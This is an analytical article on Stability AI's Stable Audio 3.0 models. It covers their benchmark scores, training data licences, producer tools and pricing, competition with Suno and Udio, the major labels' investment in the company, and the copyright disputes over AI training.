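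| Model | Overall quality | Match to prompt | Musicality | FAD (lower is better) | CLAP (higher is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Audio 3.0 Large | 3.95 | 3.80 | 4.30 | 0.101 | 0.393 | 0.81 |
| Stable Audio 3.0 Medium | 4.20 | 4.25 | 4.15 | 0.107 | 0.390 | 0.78 |
| Stable Audio 3.0 Small | 3.20 | 3.60 | 3.15 | 0.145 | 0.393 | 0.45 |
| Stable Audio 2.5 | 3.90 | 4.30 | 3.70 | 0.106 | 0.395 | 0.85 |
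| ACE-Step 1.5 | 3.35 | 3.30 | 3.15 | 0.193 | 0.321 | 6.23 |
| DiffRhythm 2 | 3.05 | 2.10 | 2.60 | 0.293 | 0.158 | 3.88 |

Medium and Large did better than the outside models on every measure. Listeners found them more musical than Stable Audio 2.5, but about as good overall and no better at following prompts. Small is very fast, but its overall rating was slightly below ACE-Step's.

The test was small. Every average is a multiple of 0.05, which suggests that each model received only about 20 ratings, and individual ratings varied by around a point. Even so, Large's 0.6-point lead over Stable Audio 2.5 in musicality is probably real, but Medium's 0.25-point lead over Large in overall quality could easily be chance.

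The choice of competitors also favoured Stability AI. The researchers tested ACE-Step and DiffRhythm, which can both generate complete songs with vocals, only on instrumental music. This was the only fair way to compare them with a model that can't generate vocals, but it left out much of what they were built to do. The researchers did not test any other company's closed commercial models.

Fréchet Audio Distance, or FAD, measures how far a collection of generated tracks differs from a collection of real ones. A network called CLAP, trained to match sounds with descriptions, first converts each track into a list of numbers. The distance between the two collections is then:

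FAD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The average of the real lists is μ₁, and the average of the generated lists is μ₂. The tables Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the numbers in each collection vary together, and tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. FAD is zero when both collections have the same average and variation.

A low FAD means that the generated tracks resemble the real ones as a group. It does not measure whether any particular track is good, and a model can get a poor FAD because of something listeners hardly notice. Woosh Flow, a sound-effects model, scored badly partly because it leaves out some frequencies, although listeners rated its quality at 3.45, close to Medium's 3.65.

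To calculate the CLAP score, a network converts the prompt and the track into lists of numbers and measures how closely the two point in the same direction. The score is a poor measure of musicality. Small and Large both score 0.393, but listeners rated Small 3.15 for musicality and Large 4.30. Stability AI also trained the 3.0 models to do well on a similar measure, calculated by its own CLAP network, so some of their advantage over other developers' models may come from that training.

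In tests on five-second effects from a BBC collection, 3.0 had better automatic scores than all the outside models. Large's FAD was 0.358, against 0.580 for Woosh Flow and 0.501 for Stable Audio Open. Large was also faster than Stable Audio Open, taking 0.64 seconds against 12.3. But listeners rated Medium only 0.20 points higher than Woosh Flow for quality and 0.15 points higher for matching the prompt, and there were too few ratings to be sure of differences that small.

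The researchers added a short label to the prompts for 3.0, marking the track as instrumental music or a sound effect. They found that the label improved the results significantly, and they recommend that everyone use it. Users who type only a description may get worse music than the researchers did in these tests.

### Vocals and long pieces

Stable Audio does not generate vocals, so it cannot produce most popular songs in their finished form. Someone could still use it to make a backing track and record a singer over that. But the model returns a single stereo mix, with no separate recordings of the drums, bass and other instruments, and it has no command for removing one of them. The researchers left out editing by written instruction because it usually requires training data with the instruments recorded separately.

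Large follows prompts less closely in longer tracks. Its CLAP score drops from 0.393 at two minutes to 0.277 at the maximum length of six minutes and 20 seconds. After listening informally, Evans and colleagues attributed this to the training data, in which most long recordings were ambient or classical music. Someone who asks for six minutes of fast dance music may therefore get something slow and atmospheric.

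Scores were worse for 20-second pieces than for two-minute ones, and most of the short music recordings in the training data were loops. At 20 seconds, Stable Audio 2.5 has a better FAD than any 3.0 model, even though it generates unnecessary silence.

It is harder to judge how well the models handle musical structure, such as a returning theme or a section that builds to a climax. The transformer works on the whole track at once, so the opening can influence the ending. *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* argues that this is enough to produce coherent long pieces without a separate planning model. That seems plausible, but the published listening scores for music from 3.0 cover only two-minute tracks. The only quality scores for longer tracks were FAD and CLAP, and neither directly measures whether a piece develops in a satisfying way.

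The models edit music better than they continue it. When Large replaced a section of a music track, the edited recording had a FAD of 0.047, compared with 0.071 when it continued a track from its opening. This is as expected, because a replaced section usually has original music on both sides to guide the model. Small did worse at both tasks, and its joins were less smooth.

### What the models learned from

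AudioSparx supplied about 800,000 songs, sound effects and instrument recordings for the first Stable Audio, The Decoder reports. Versions 2.0 and 2.5 also used the AudioSparx library. Stability AI trained 2.0 on a selection of about 19,500 hours, two-thirds of it music, and Parker and colleagues used the same selection for the new autoencoder.

Stable Audio Open was trained on different data. *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026) lists about 486,000 Creative Commons recordings from Freesound, a sound-sharing site, and the Free Music Archive. Evans and colleagues put the Freesound part at 472,618, which leaves only about 13,000 from the Free Music Archive. This probably explains much of the model's weakness at music.

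Stability AI trained Medium and Large on 806,284 recordings from AudioSparx and the same 472,618 from Freesound. It first trained Small on both collections, then finished training the music version on AudioSparx alone and the effects version on a better-quality selection from Freesound.

Stability AI calls all this "fully licensed data". This is accurate in that every recording came with a licence, but the licences are of two kinds. AudioSparx gave permission through a partnership with Stability AI, though Evans and colleagues do not describe the partnership's terms. Freesound uploaders, whose recordings make up 37% of the files used to train Medium and Large, made no agreement with the company but had licensed their work to the public. More than half of their files carry a licence that gives up nearly all rights. Most of the others require credit, and a few have an older licence meant for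 sampling.

A Creative Commons licence offers little protection if the person who uploaded the recording did not own it. To find commercial music on Freesound, the researchers used software to flag any file with at least 30 seconds of apparent music. They then sent the flagged files to a content detection company and removed everything it identified as copyrighted. A shorter clip from a commercial song could have escaped this check. Even so, Stability AI offers Enterprise customers protection against legal claims.

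Neither source is a major record company. 24matins reported in October 2026 that the three majors had licensed their catalogues for training as part of the August funding deal, and that Stability AI had launched three new audio models since then. 24matins did not name the models, but they are almost certainly the 3.0 family, which has three sizes and three models with open weights, and also makes instrumental tracks and short clips from written prompts.

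If so, the article has the order wrong, because 3.0 came out three months before the deal. In its August announcement, Stability AI wrote that the funding came "on the heels of" the 3.0 launch and promoted 3.0 as the model in its new plugin for musicians. The company had said in May that it was already building its next models for professionals on the 3.0 architecture. It also has partnerships with Universal and Warner to develop music tools, but the models available that autumn were trained on stock music and Freesound, not on the major labels' recordings.

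## The tools offered to musicians and their competitors

On August 18, 2026, Stability AI released early test versions of a plugin and a new editor at StableAudio.com, both for making music with Stable Audio 3.0. In early December, the company was still inviting visitors to its home page to "try the beta". 24matins reported that Stability AI had launched AI music-editing software since its August funding deal. The software is almost certainly the web editor, though that came out a week before the company announced the deal.

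### The plugin and the web editor

Most producers work in a digital audio workstation (DAW), a program for recording, editing and mixing music, such as Logic Pro or Ableton Live. The Stable Audio plugin is a smaller program that runs inside the DAW, in the slot normally used for a synthesiser. The producer describes a sound and chooses a length, and the plugin generates audio at the project's tempo. It keeps several attempts in a playlist so the producer can compare them, according to Stability AI's *Sharing a new way to work with Stable Audio*.

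The plugin can use Stable Audio 3.0 Large on the company's servers or run smaller models on the producer's computer. Stability AI's *Stable Audio DAW Plugin Guide* mentions credits only for Large, so the local models probably cost nothing to use. They may also be good enough, since listeners in the company's own test rated Medium about as highly as Large.

At launch the plugin ran only on Macs. The guide says that a Windows version and support for AAX, the plugin format that Pro Tools requires, are planned. The lack of AAX support is a serious gap in a product for professionals, because many commercial studios use Pro Tools. Dubspot's *Stable Audio Plugin*, a first look from a music production site, says the download page already listed Pro Tools, but the guide is more likely to be right because it lists the formats individually.

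The web editor can do more. Its Full Mix setting sends the prompt straight to the model, which returns one finished stereo track. With Multi-Track, an AI agent plans an arrangement and then has the model generate each part separately. This partly makes up for the model's inability to split a finished mix into instruments. But Stability AI's *How to use Stable Audio* warns that the agent makes musical decisions the user did not ask for, and the company still calls the feature experimental.

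A session holds four active tracks. To make room for more, the user can "bounce" several tracks (mix them down to one) and has an hour to undo it. A chat assistant also accepts requests such as "the drums are too busy" and can regenerate a part in response.

### Making a drum loop

Suppose a producer is writing a house track at 128 beats per minute and needs drums that end with a fill. At that tempo, 30 seconds is exactly 16 bars of four beats. In the web editor, the work would go like this:

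1. The producer selects Full Mix and the 30-second length, then types a prompt. Stability AI's *Stable Audio 3.0 Prompt Guide* recommends starting with the genre and main instruments, followed by the mood and production style. "House, drum machine, crisp hi-hats, dry and punchy, 128 BPM" would do. This costs four credits.
2. The last four bars turn out to be dull. The producer selects the audio from 22.5 to 30 seconds, chooses Replace Section and asks for a fill on the toms. A slider controls how far the new audio can depart from the music around it, according to Stability AI's *Multitrack Editor & Session View*. This costs another four credits.
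3. The producer adjusts the volume, adds effects and perhaps reverses a cymbal. These changes are free because the model does not generate anything new.
4. The producer exports the loop as a WAV file, a standard uncompressed format, and drags it onto a track in the DAW.

When there is more than one track, the editor can also export "stems", a separate file for each part. Stability AI's *Make your first mix with Stable Audio* describes both options.

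The plugin generates the loop inside the DAW, so the producer would not have to export it. But at launch it could only turn text into audio. To change the last four bars, the producer would have had to generate the whole loop again or go back to the web editor. It is also unclear how precisely the generated drums keep to the project's tempo, which Dubspot had not tested. Even a small error would be audible against other instruments after 16 bars.

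### Prices and rights

The table uses the prices in Stability AI's *Stable Audio Subscription Plans and Credits*. The last two columns assume that every loop takes eight credits, as in the example.

| Plan | Price per month | Credits per month | Loops per month | Cost per loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | $12 | 660 | 82 | 14.5 cents |
| Pro | $30 | 1,800 | 225 | 13.3 cents |
| Studio | $90 | 6,000 | 750 | 12.0 cents |
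| Max | $199 | 14,000 | 1,750 | 11.4 cents |

CostBench's *All Stable Audio Plans & Pricing* (2026) listed the same four prices in October under mostly different plan names. New users get 50 free credits, enough for six such loops. Monthly credits expire at the end of each billing period, but credits bought separately do not.

The real cost of a usable result depends on how many attempts it takes. A Creator subscriber who generated ten loops and kept one, without editing it, would pay about 73 cents for it. That is still cheap, so price is unlikely to be what puts producers off.

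Stability AI tells users that they own what they generate and can sell it, with no limit on downloads. Dubspot notes that larger organisations still need an Enterprise licence. Users who own a recording under the company's terms might not hold copyright in it. American copyright law protects only human authorship, so a producer might be unable to stop someone else from copying an unedited loop.

### Humming and beatboxing

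24matins reported on October 4 that an upcoming update would let users hum a melody or beatbox a drum pattern to guide the result. Stability AI does not appear to have released the update by early December.

An older Stability AI guide already describes a test feature that let people record their voice as a starting point for a backing track, and the current editor can make variations on existing audio. The planned update sounds more precise, since users would presumably expect the model to keep their tune or rhythm. That could matter more to musicians than better sound quality, because a drummer can tap out an unusual rhythm in seconds but might struggle to describe it in a prompt.

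### Part of a song or all of it

Suno, the largest AI music start-up, became popular with a different kind of tool, which turns a typed prompt into a complete song, with vocals, in seconds. Lazarus (2026), writing in Fortune, describes a Suno investor who uses it to make songs for her son. She does not need to know their key or have the bass on a separate track.

A producer usually has part of a song already and needs a sound that fits its tempo, key and length and can be changed later. A plain drum loop may be more useful to them than an excellent finished song. Selling to producers also gives Stability AI a much smaller market, because far more people enjoy hearing a new song than know how to use a DAW.

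Suno now also targets producers with Suno Studio, a DAW that runs in a web browser and is part of its Premier subscription. Dubspot gives the price as $24 a month, paid annually, and says that Studio includes a synthesiser and unlimited stem exports. Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026), from October 8, announced better detection of the first beat in a clip and a way to stretch clips to match a project's tempo, both of which are important for assembling a track.

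Stability AI also has competitors inside traditional DAWs. On November 6, the audio software company Waves released ILLUGEN 2.5, which generates samples from text, including vocals. It works as a plugin in all DAWs, and Waves and Steinberg have integrated it into Steinberg's DAW, Cubase 16 (*Waves and Steinberg collaborate to bring ILLUGEN 2.5 sample creation*, 2026). Google's music research project, Magenta, has released a plugin called The Infinite Crate and published its code for anyone to modify.

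### Suno, Udio, Klay and Spotify

The table compares the companies on the most recent figures available from 2026. The deals are those that concern AI music.

| Company | Music product | Users | Deals with the majors | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Instrumental tools for producers | Not published | Partnerships with Universal and Warner | $76 million raised in August |
| Suno | Complete songs and a browser DAW | Over 100 million to date; 2 million subscribers | Warner | $400 million raised in June; $5.4 billion valuation |
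| Udio | Songs that stay on its platform | — | Universal and Warner | — |
| Klay | Planned remix service for fans | — | Universal, Sony and Warner | — |
| Spotify | Streaming, with a planned AI remix tool | 761 million a month, including 293 million subscribers | Universal, Sony and Warner | Will charge extra for the remix tool |

Suno is far ahead of Stability AI commercially. Lazarus reports that Suno has annual recurring revenue of $300 million, the amount its subscriptions would bring in over a year at their current level, or $12.50 a month per subscriber. That annual figure is more than five times the turnover that Stability AI's British company reported for 2024, even including its income from images. Yet the two companies had roughly the same number of employees in the first half of 2026. The Decoder put Suno's staff at about 200 in June and said the company expected to grow by up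 to 70% by the end of the year.

Suno's June funding round more than doubled its valuation from seven months earlier. Lightspeed, which co-led Stability AI's 2022 seed round, was among the existing investors that put in more money, according to SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI music startup Suno AI raises over $400M* (2026).

Suno's weakness is its dispute with the record companies. Universal and Sony are suing it over its training data, and a heavy defeat could be expensive. Warner settled its lawsuit in 2025. As part of that deal, Suno agreed to shut down its original model and build a new one on licensed material, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026).

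Udio also settled with Warner, and has licences from Universal, the independent-label group Merlin and the publisher Kobalt. But it has accepted what the industry calls a "walled garden", in which users cannot download their songs or release them elsewhere. Producers therefore can't put Udio tracks in a DAW, so Udio barely competes with the Stable Audio plugin. Warner Music Group (2025) described Udio's planned service as a place for creating, listening to and discovering music. Suno insisted on keeping downloads, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement*.

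Spotify's planned tool will let subscribers make AI covers and remixes of songs by artists who have agreed to take part. It would not help a producer who needs a drum loop. But if 1% of Spotify's subscribers paid for it, the tool would have 2.9 million customers, more than Suno has now.

In September 2026, Warner's chief executive wrote that Spotify, Udio, Klay and Stability AI would all launch services for fans to remix and interact with music. Stability AI's inclusion is surprising because the company says it makes tools for professionals. He may have been grouping his partners loosely, or Stability AI may be helping to build something for ordinary listeners, which would give it a much larger market but put it in competition with Spotify.

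### Julian Parker leaves for Spotify

Spotify has also hired Julian Parker, one of the main researchers behind Stable Audio. He announced the move on May 22, 2026, two days after Stability AI released Stable Audio 3.0 and a day after Spotify and Universal announced their remix deal. Parker had joined Stability AI from TikTok in 2024 and said he had waited for the new models to come out before sharing the news (Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI's Julian Parker, a key researcher behind Stable Audio*).

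Parker gave no sign of a falling-out and said he had "zero doubt" that his former colleagues would do even greater things. He is based in London, so the company's move to Los Angeles may have made him harder to keep. Stability AI has published the method behind the new autoencoder, and the rest of the team can build on it. The greater worry is that Spotify, Suno and others can afford to hire more of the team.

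### Is the licensed product better?

According to Music Business Worldwide's report on the 3.0 launch, Stability AI says AI designed around artists can succeed only if people find licensed services better to use than unlicensed ones. That is a sensible standard for its music business, because most musicians will not put up with a worse tool for long, even if they approve of its licensed training data.

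Stable Audio can't make songs with vocals, so it is more useful to producers who need instrumental parts. They can generate audio inside their DAW, even offline, and export it freely, with less reason to worry that a record company will object to the training data. No published listening test compares Stable Audio 3.0 with Suno, so it is hard to say which sounds better.

The test will also become less useful if Suno moves fully to licensed models. Stability AI would then have to beat another licensed product that has many more users and can generate vocals. If Suno keeps unlimited downloads, they would no longer distinguish Stability AI from Suno either.

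### Reviews and use by musicians

Early reviews of the models were favourable. Dubspot's *Stable Audio 3 Is Stability AI's Most Useful Audio Release Yet* (2026) said that earlier versions were interesting but not something a producer would use in a working session. It considered 3.0 a real change, with the lack of vocals and lyrics as the main drawback, and rated it 7.8, or "Good".

Its August article on the plugin is much weaker evidence, because the writers had not installed the plugin and relied on Stability AI's own pages. They recommended it to Mac users who want loops, sound effects or instrumental ideas. They were less impressed by the web editor, which has four tracks and a chat box, and called it "a sketchbook" rather than a DAW.

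There is little public evidence of how many working musicians use either tool. Stability AI does not appear to publish subscriber numbers for Stable Audio. The "trusted by" section of its home page shows the logos of Universal, Warner, Arm and other companies, but no musicians. Accounts from a few well-known producers of how they used the plugin on a released track would be more convincing than these logos.

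### Akkaraju's prediction

On September 29, 2026, Akkaraju predicted that within a year Stability AI's tools would be essential to making all music, according to the headline of Cheng's report from a conference at the University of California, Los Angeles. Taken literally, this will not happen, because string quartets and punk bands can make records without AI, and many will want to.

A more reasonable version would be that most professional producers use the company's tools regularly by September 2027. Stability AI would first need finished versions for Windows and Pro Tools. Strong evidence for this would include hundreds of thousands of paying users, or DAW makers building Stable Audio into their software. It would also help if Universal and Warner's producers used the tools on commercial releases without being paid to promote them.

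Akkaraju's prediction would look wrong if the plugin were still in beta next September, or if producers were switching easily between Stable Audio and its rivals, since a tool that is easy to replace isn't essential. The Cubase deal already counts slightly against him, because Steinberg chose another company's generator less than six weeks after he spoke.

Even the weaker version is unlikely to come true within a year. AI sample generators may well be a normal part of DAWs by then, but Stability AI will probably be one of several companies supplying them.

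## The record companies' licences and shares

In August 2026, Universal, Warner and Sony bought shares in Stability AI. Paine reported in *Stability AI secures $76m in new funding*, an article for the trade magazine Music Week, that Stability AI is probably the first AI company to sell shares to all three major record companies in one round. Universal and Warner had already agreed to develop music tools with the company. It is less clear whether any of the three has let Stability AI train models on its music, because press reports disagree and the company's announcements do not mention it.

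### Partnerships, licences and shares

In a development partnership, two companies work on a product together. A record company might introduce Stability AI's researchers to its producers, who would test early versions of a tool. The partnership alone would not allow Stability AI to train a model on any of the record company's songs.

A licence is a contract in which a copyright owner permits a particular use. Commercial music usually involves two copyrights, one in the composition (the melody and words) and one in the sound recording, and they often belong to different companies. Suppose a Warner singer records a song she wrote with someone signed to Sony's publishing business. Warner might be able to license the recording and her part of the composition, but Stability AI would still need Sony's permission for the rest. Making Scene's *The Labels Aren’t Fighting AI. They’re Buying Into It*,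 an article for independent musicians, notes that producers, guest singers and session players may also have contracts that limit what a recording's owner can do with it.

A licence for one purpose doesn't automatically cover another. An artist might allow fans to remix a song but refuse to let a company train an AI model on it. *From Litigation to Deals* (2026), by the law firm Venable, argues that the industry needs to be able to enforce either choice.

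A record company that owns shares in Stability AI profits if Stability AI becomes more valuable, but the shareholding does not give Stability AI the right to use the record company's music.

| Company | Development partnership | Shares | Licence to train on its music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | October 30, 2025 | August 2026 | Reported, but not announced |
| Warner | November 19, 2025 | August 2026 | Reported, but not announced |
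| Sony | None announced by August 2026 | August 2026 | Reported by 24matins only, and not announced |

### What Universal and Warner agreed to do

Universal's agreement is mostly about research. Stability AI (2025) said its staff would work with Universal's artists to find out what they need, explore new ways of recording and composing, and study how musicians respond to the technology. Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, said his company would consider only tools built on models "that are trained responsibly".

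Warner's announcement came less than three weeks later and is vaguer. Stability AI (2025) promised professional tools using "ethically trained models" and "new pathways for revenue". Neither announcement includes a release date, a price or a statement that the record company has licensed any music to Stability AI.

The Universal announcement describes the planned tools as "fully licensed", but the licences could come from someone other than Universal. It also says that Stability AI trained its existing audio models only on licensed data, which came from AudioSparx and Freesound. A new tool built on the same recordings would fit the description without using any of Universal's music.

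Universal was much more specific about its deal with Udio, which it announced within a day of its alliance with Stability AI. Universal Music Group (2025) referred to "new license agreements for recorded music and publishing", which covers both copyrights. Universal was also settling a lawsuit against Udio, so it had more reason to spell out the terms, but the announcement still shows that it could state clearly when it had granted a licence.

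The Next Web notes that Sony had no comparable partnership with Stability AI, and the August announcement calls Universal, Warner and EA "existing strategic partners" but does not include Sony among them. Sony does license music to AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *Major Music Labels Strike Deals With New AI Streaming Service* (2025) reported that all three majors had licensed their works to Klay. Sony may want to see what Stability AI builds before committing its artists.

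### Have the majors licensed their catalogues?

According to 24matins, all three majors licensed their catalogues for training as part of the August funding deal. Interspace Music's *Stability AI Secures $76 Million Series B With All Three Majors* instead says that Universal and Warner signed licensing agreements about a year before the funding, to build models from their catalogues, and does not mention a licence from Sony. SiliconANGLE's *Major record labels, AMD back $76M round for Stability AI* (2026) says only that Universal and Warner are developing music production tools with the company.

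Stability AI does not mention a catalogue licence in its funding announcement. This is surprising, because permission to train on the music of the three largest record companies would be more unusual than the $76 million, and the company advertised its "fully licensed data" in the same announcement.

24matins was apparently wrong about when Stable Audio 3.0 came out, but its claim about licences may still come from someone who would know. The Information had published a profile of Sean Parker, *Sean Parker Spreads the Gospel of AI Music*, by October 2. The 24matins article, which appeared on October 4, paraphrases Parker's views and covers many of the same topics. If it was summarising the profile, the information about licences could have come from Parker himself, perhaps with some details lost.

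The Financial Times reported in 2025 that record companies including Universal and Warner were negotiating licences with several AI start-ups, among them Stability AI. The record companies wanted payment each time someone used their music, as they get from streaming services, instead of a lump sum.

In September 2026, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, wrote in a note to staff that Suno's newest models would be the first to let Warner's artists and songwriters earn money from the creation of music as well as from listening, Axios reported. Warner had been Stability AI's partner for ten months by then, and the note suggests that any licence it had given Stability AI had not yet earned Warner's artists much. So either Stability AI had no licence from Warner, or it had not yet released a product that used one.

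Universal and Warner have probably agreed to license at least some music for future models, and 24matins probably linked this to the funding round by mistake. There is too little evidence to say whether Sony has also agreed to license its music.

No licence terms are public. They would cover which recordings Stability AI can use, whether the permission extends to compositions, and what happens to a model when the licence ends. Whether Stability AI could publish a model's weights is a more awkward question for the company. If it did, anyone could download a model trained on Universal's catalogue and adapt it, and Universal could never withdraw it. The majors would probably insist on closed weights, so Stability AI's best music models are likely to become less open as it relies more on their music.

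### The Series B

The August round raised $76 million from 11 named investors. Six were new: the three majors, EA, AMD Ventures (the investment arm of the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices) and Pacific Alliance Ventures. Coatue, Greycroft, Kadmos Capital, Parker and Schmidt had invested before. The company also listed ten earlier backers, including WPP, Lightspeed and James Cameron, but did not say they took part. O'Shaughnessy Ventures, which invested in both the seed round and the rescue, is missing from the list.

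Stability AI did not disclose a valuation or how much each investor paid, so the size of the majors' stakes is unknown, but they are probably small. If all 11 investors had paid equally, each would have put in about $6.9 million. At a valuation of $500 million including the new money, each would own 1.4% of the company, and the three majors together would own 4.1%. At $1 billion, its 2022 valuation, the three would own about 2.1%.

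Thomas Laffont, who co-founded Coatue, joined the board as part of the round. He apparently replaced Colin Bryant, who had represented Coatue since the rescue and is no longer listed. The other directors are Parker, Akkaraju, Cameron and Settle. None of the five works for a record company, so the majors have no vote on the board, though they may have negotiated other rights, such as regular financial reports.

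### Where the $232 million came from

Stability AI says it has raised $232 million through "two equity rounds and convertible notes" since Akkaraju's appointment in June 2024. It has not published a breakdown, so the table shows the most natural one.

| Source | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The June 2024 rescue | About $80 million | Press reports |
| Later investments and convertible notes | About $76 million | Inferred by subtraction |
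| Series B, August 2026 | $76 million | Company announcement |
| Total | $232 million | Company announcement |

The middle figure is right only if the total includes the full $80 million reported for the rescue. If the company had raised only $50 million by the end of 2024, as Sifted's sources suggested, about $106 million came later. The match between the middle figure and the Series B is probably a coincidence.

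WPP supplied some of the money in between, in March 2025, and Kadmos Capital may also have contributed. The company says Kadmos was investing for a second consecutive round, but Kadmos was not among the nine investors named in June 2024. The first equity round therefore probably stayed open for some time after the rescue, which would also fit Tech.eu's report that WPP's money extended it. Other backers not on the 2024 list include Mantis Capital, Cameron and the television producer Mark Burnett.

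The announcement gives no buyers, dates or amounts for the convertible notes. Stability AI had also sold convertible notes in 2023, to Intel and others. If those turned into shares in the rescue and the company counted them in its total, part of the $232 million was money that Mostaque had already spent. The phrase "since his appointment" makes that less likely, though companies sometimes overstate how much they have raised.

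### Parker's case for asking first

Parker co-founded Napster in 1999. It let people copy music files from one another's computers for free, without permission from the record companies, which sued it within months. Napster shut down in 2001 after a court ordered it to stop the exchange of copyrighted songs. The Information quotes Parker as saying that the music industry then saw him as an "outlaw renegade".

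He now wants to work within the rules. According to 24matins, he concedes that asking for forgiveness afterwards did not go very well the first time. He later became an early investor in Spotify, which licensed its music from the record companies and grew far larger than Napster.

But breaking the rules may not have failed for everyone. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in The Washington Post's *Napster reunion spotlights a giant leap in tech company rule-breaking* (2025) that it went badly for Napster but "very well for everyone else", including, eventually, the record companies. Slashdot's *How Napster Inspired a Generation of Rule-Breaking Entrepreneurs*, a summary of the same article, adds that Napster's former marketing chief now runs music at Apple.

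Suno is a more recent problem for Parker's argument, because it built its business first and faced lawsuits later. In 2025 it settled with Warner and obtained a licence while keeping its customers, and by June 2026 investors valued it at $5.4 billion. A start-up that looked only at Suno and Stability AI might well conclude that building first and seeking licences later is more profitable. That conclusion could change if Universal and Sony win large damages, but so far Suno has had the money to keep fighting.

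The argument is stronger for the customers Stability AI wants. Making a Scene observes that a teenager making a joke song won't worry about copyright, while a film studio or advertising agency has lawyers who will. A producer can't easily replace a disputed drum part after a song is released. These customers have good reason to pay for legal certainty, even if there are fewer of them.

Parker's position also has an obvious commercial purpose. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal, Sony, Warner join $76M funding round in Stability AI* notes that the company still faces copyright lawsuits in other parts of its business. Stability AI's permission-first approach applies to music, and the company did not follow it when training its image models.

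### What each side gains

Akkaraju said the new investors bring "expertise, credibility, and direct connection to artists" as well as capital. Credibility may matter most, because a producer who fears trouble with a record company over an AI-generated part will worry less if all three majors own shares in the company that made the tool. The shares do not prevent the majors from suing Stability AI, but a lawsuit would damage their own investment.

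The majors get a say in how the tools develop, at least through the partnerships, and may earn licence fees. If producers use AI to replace samples and session recordings that the majors would have been paid for, a rise in the value of their Stability AI shares would make up for some of the loss. A successful licensed product would also help the majors argue that other AI companies could have paid for licences.

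A record company that owns part of a licensee has a conflict of interest, because higher licence fees increase its income but also raise the costs of a business it partly owns. With stakes this small, the conflict over ordinary fees is weak. If a record company with 1% of the shares cut its annual fee by $1 million, its share of Stability AI's saving would be only about $10,000.

Artists are at greater risk of losing out when shares are part of the payment. Suppose a record company could charge $10 million for a licence and would pass 30% of it, or $3 million, on to artists. If it instead took $6 million in cash and $4 million in shares, and kept all the shares, the artists would receive $1.8 million. That is $1.2 million less, although the total payment would be worth the same to the record company. There is no public evidence that this happened at Stability AI. The company described the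 $76 million as "new capital", which suggests that the majors paid cash, but the price they paid is secret, and a discount on the shares could have the same effect.

The majors' investment could also return to them as licence fees, just as much of Intel's investment in 2023 was meant to return to Intel. The $76 million would then fund less new work than it appears to. Again, there is no evidence of this, and only the contracts could rule it out.

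The majors' praise for Stability AI is also less convincing now that they own part of it. The Next Web remarks that the companies that will judge the product also hold the shares. A better test would be whether producers with no connection to the majors pay for the product.

### Consent and pay for artists

Many musicians object to AI companies. The singer-songwriter Tift Merritt, co-chair of the Artist Rights Alliance, said that AI music uses musicians' work "without transparency, consent, or payment" (WBUR, 2026). She helped organise a campaign urging AI companies to seek licences. By that standard, Stability AI's approach to music is an improvement.

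A licence from a record company does not necessarily mean the artist has consented. Many recording contracts give the company control of the recordings, so it might be able to license them for AI training without asking the artist. *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*, an analysis by the law firm Manatt, calls consent from artists and songwriters crucial to a fair partnership. It adds that the contributors to one recording may disagree, and an artist might welcome some uses of AI and dislike others.

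The timing of consent also matters, because Stability AI can easily leave a song out before training begins, but removing its influence afterwards is much harder and could mean training the model again. An artist who is asked after training therefore has little real choice. The Universal and Warner announcements both promise to consult artists about the tools, which is useful, but neither says that artists will be able to opt in or out of having their songs used for training.

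Manatt also asks when artists would be paid, whether they could audit the figures, and whether AI income would count toward recoupment. A record company often pays an artist an advance and then keeps the artist's royalties until it has recovered the advance. If AI income counted, an artist who still owed $50,000 and earned $500 from AI would receive nothing, and the debt would fall to $49,500.

The payments may be small in any case. If 100,000 people paid $12 a month for Stable Audio and Stability AI set aside 20% for rightsholders, the total would be $2.88 million a year. Divided equally among a million recordings, that would be $2.88 each, before the record company took its share. Payment per use would be fairer to the artists whose music most influences the model's output, but it is hard to tell which recordings influenced a particular drum loop. Universal has said it wants AI products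 that provide "accurate attribution", but has not explained how Stability AI's would do it.

Making a Scene objects mainly to the shares, arguing that musicians supply the ingredients while the majors "have started buying a piece of the bakery". It accepts that not every musician in a training set should become a shareholder. More practically, it suggests that artists ask for recurring payments, reports on how their music is used, and limits on future uses, so that they also benefit if the model becomes valuable.

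That demand is reasonable. Independent musicians may even be better placed to make it than artists signed to a major label, because they often own their recordings and can refuse a bad offer. But they have far less bargaining power, and Stability AI can probably do without any one of them.

Kyncl's note to staff is the closest the majors have come to a reply. He wrote that Warner's artists and songwriters would share the revenue from Suno's subscribers, and that this kind of income would grow as Stability AI and others launched services for fans. That answers part of the objection about pay, but the note, as Axios reported it, gives no percentage for artists and doesn't mention the record companies' shares.

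When Sony and Warner sold shares in Spotify in 2018, both paid part of the proceeds to their artists. The announcements about Stability AI contain no promise to share such proceeds with artists.

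## The copyright disputes over training data

Ed Newton-Rex, who led the team that made the first Stable Audio, resigned in November 2023, two months after its release. His team had trained the model on licensed music, but in October Stability AI had told the US Copyright Office that developers could lawfully train AI on copyrighted works without permission. Newton-Rex said publicly that he was leaving because he could not change his colleagues' minds. He later founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI models whose developers had permission to use their training data.

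Stability AI relied on fair use, a rule in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. The company argued that training benefits society and has a different purpose from publishing copies, because a model learns general patterns from existing works and uses them to make new ones. Newton-Rex answered that generative models can harm the market for the works they learned from by producing competing work. He also thought it wrong for companies worth billions to use creators' work this way without asking.

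American judges disagree on the same point. In June 2025, two judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books by training language models on them. According to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, the judge in the Anthropic case rejected the idea that competition from AI text counts as harm when the text infringes no copyright. The judge in the Meta case thought it could count, but found that the plaintiffs had not proved it. Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, also lists a Delaware ruling against the AI developer Ross (2026). By July 2026, no appeals court had ruled on fair use in any of the three cases.

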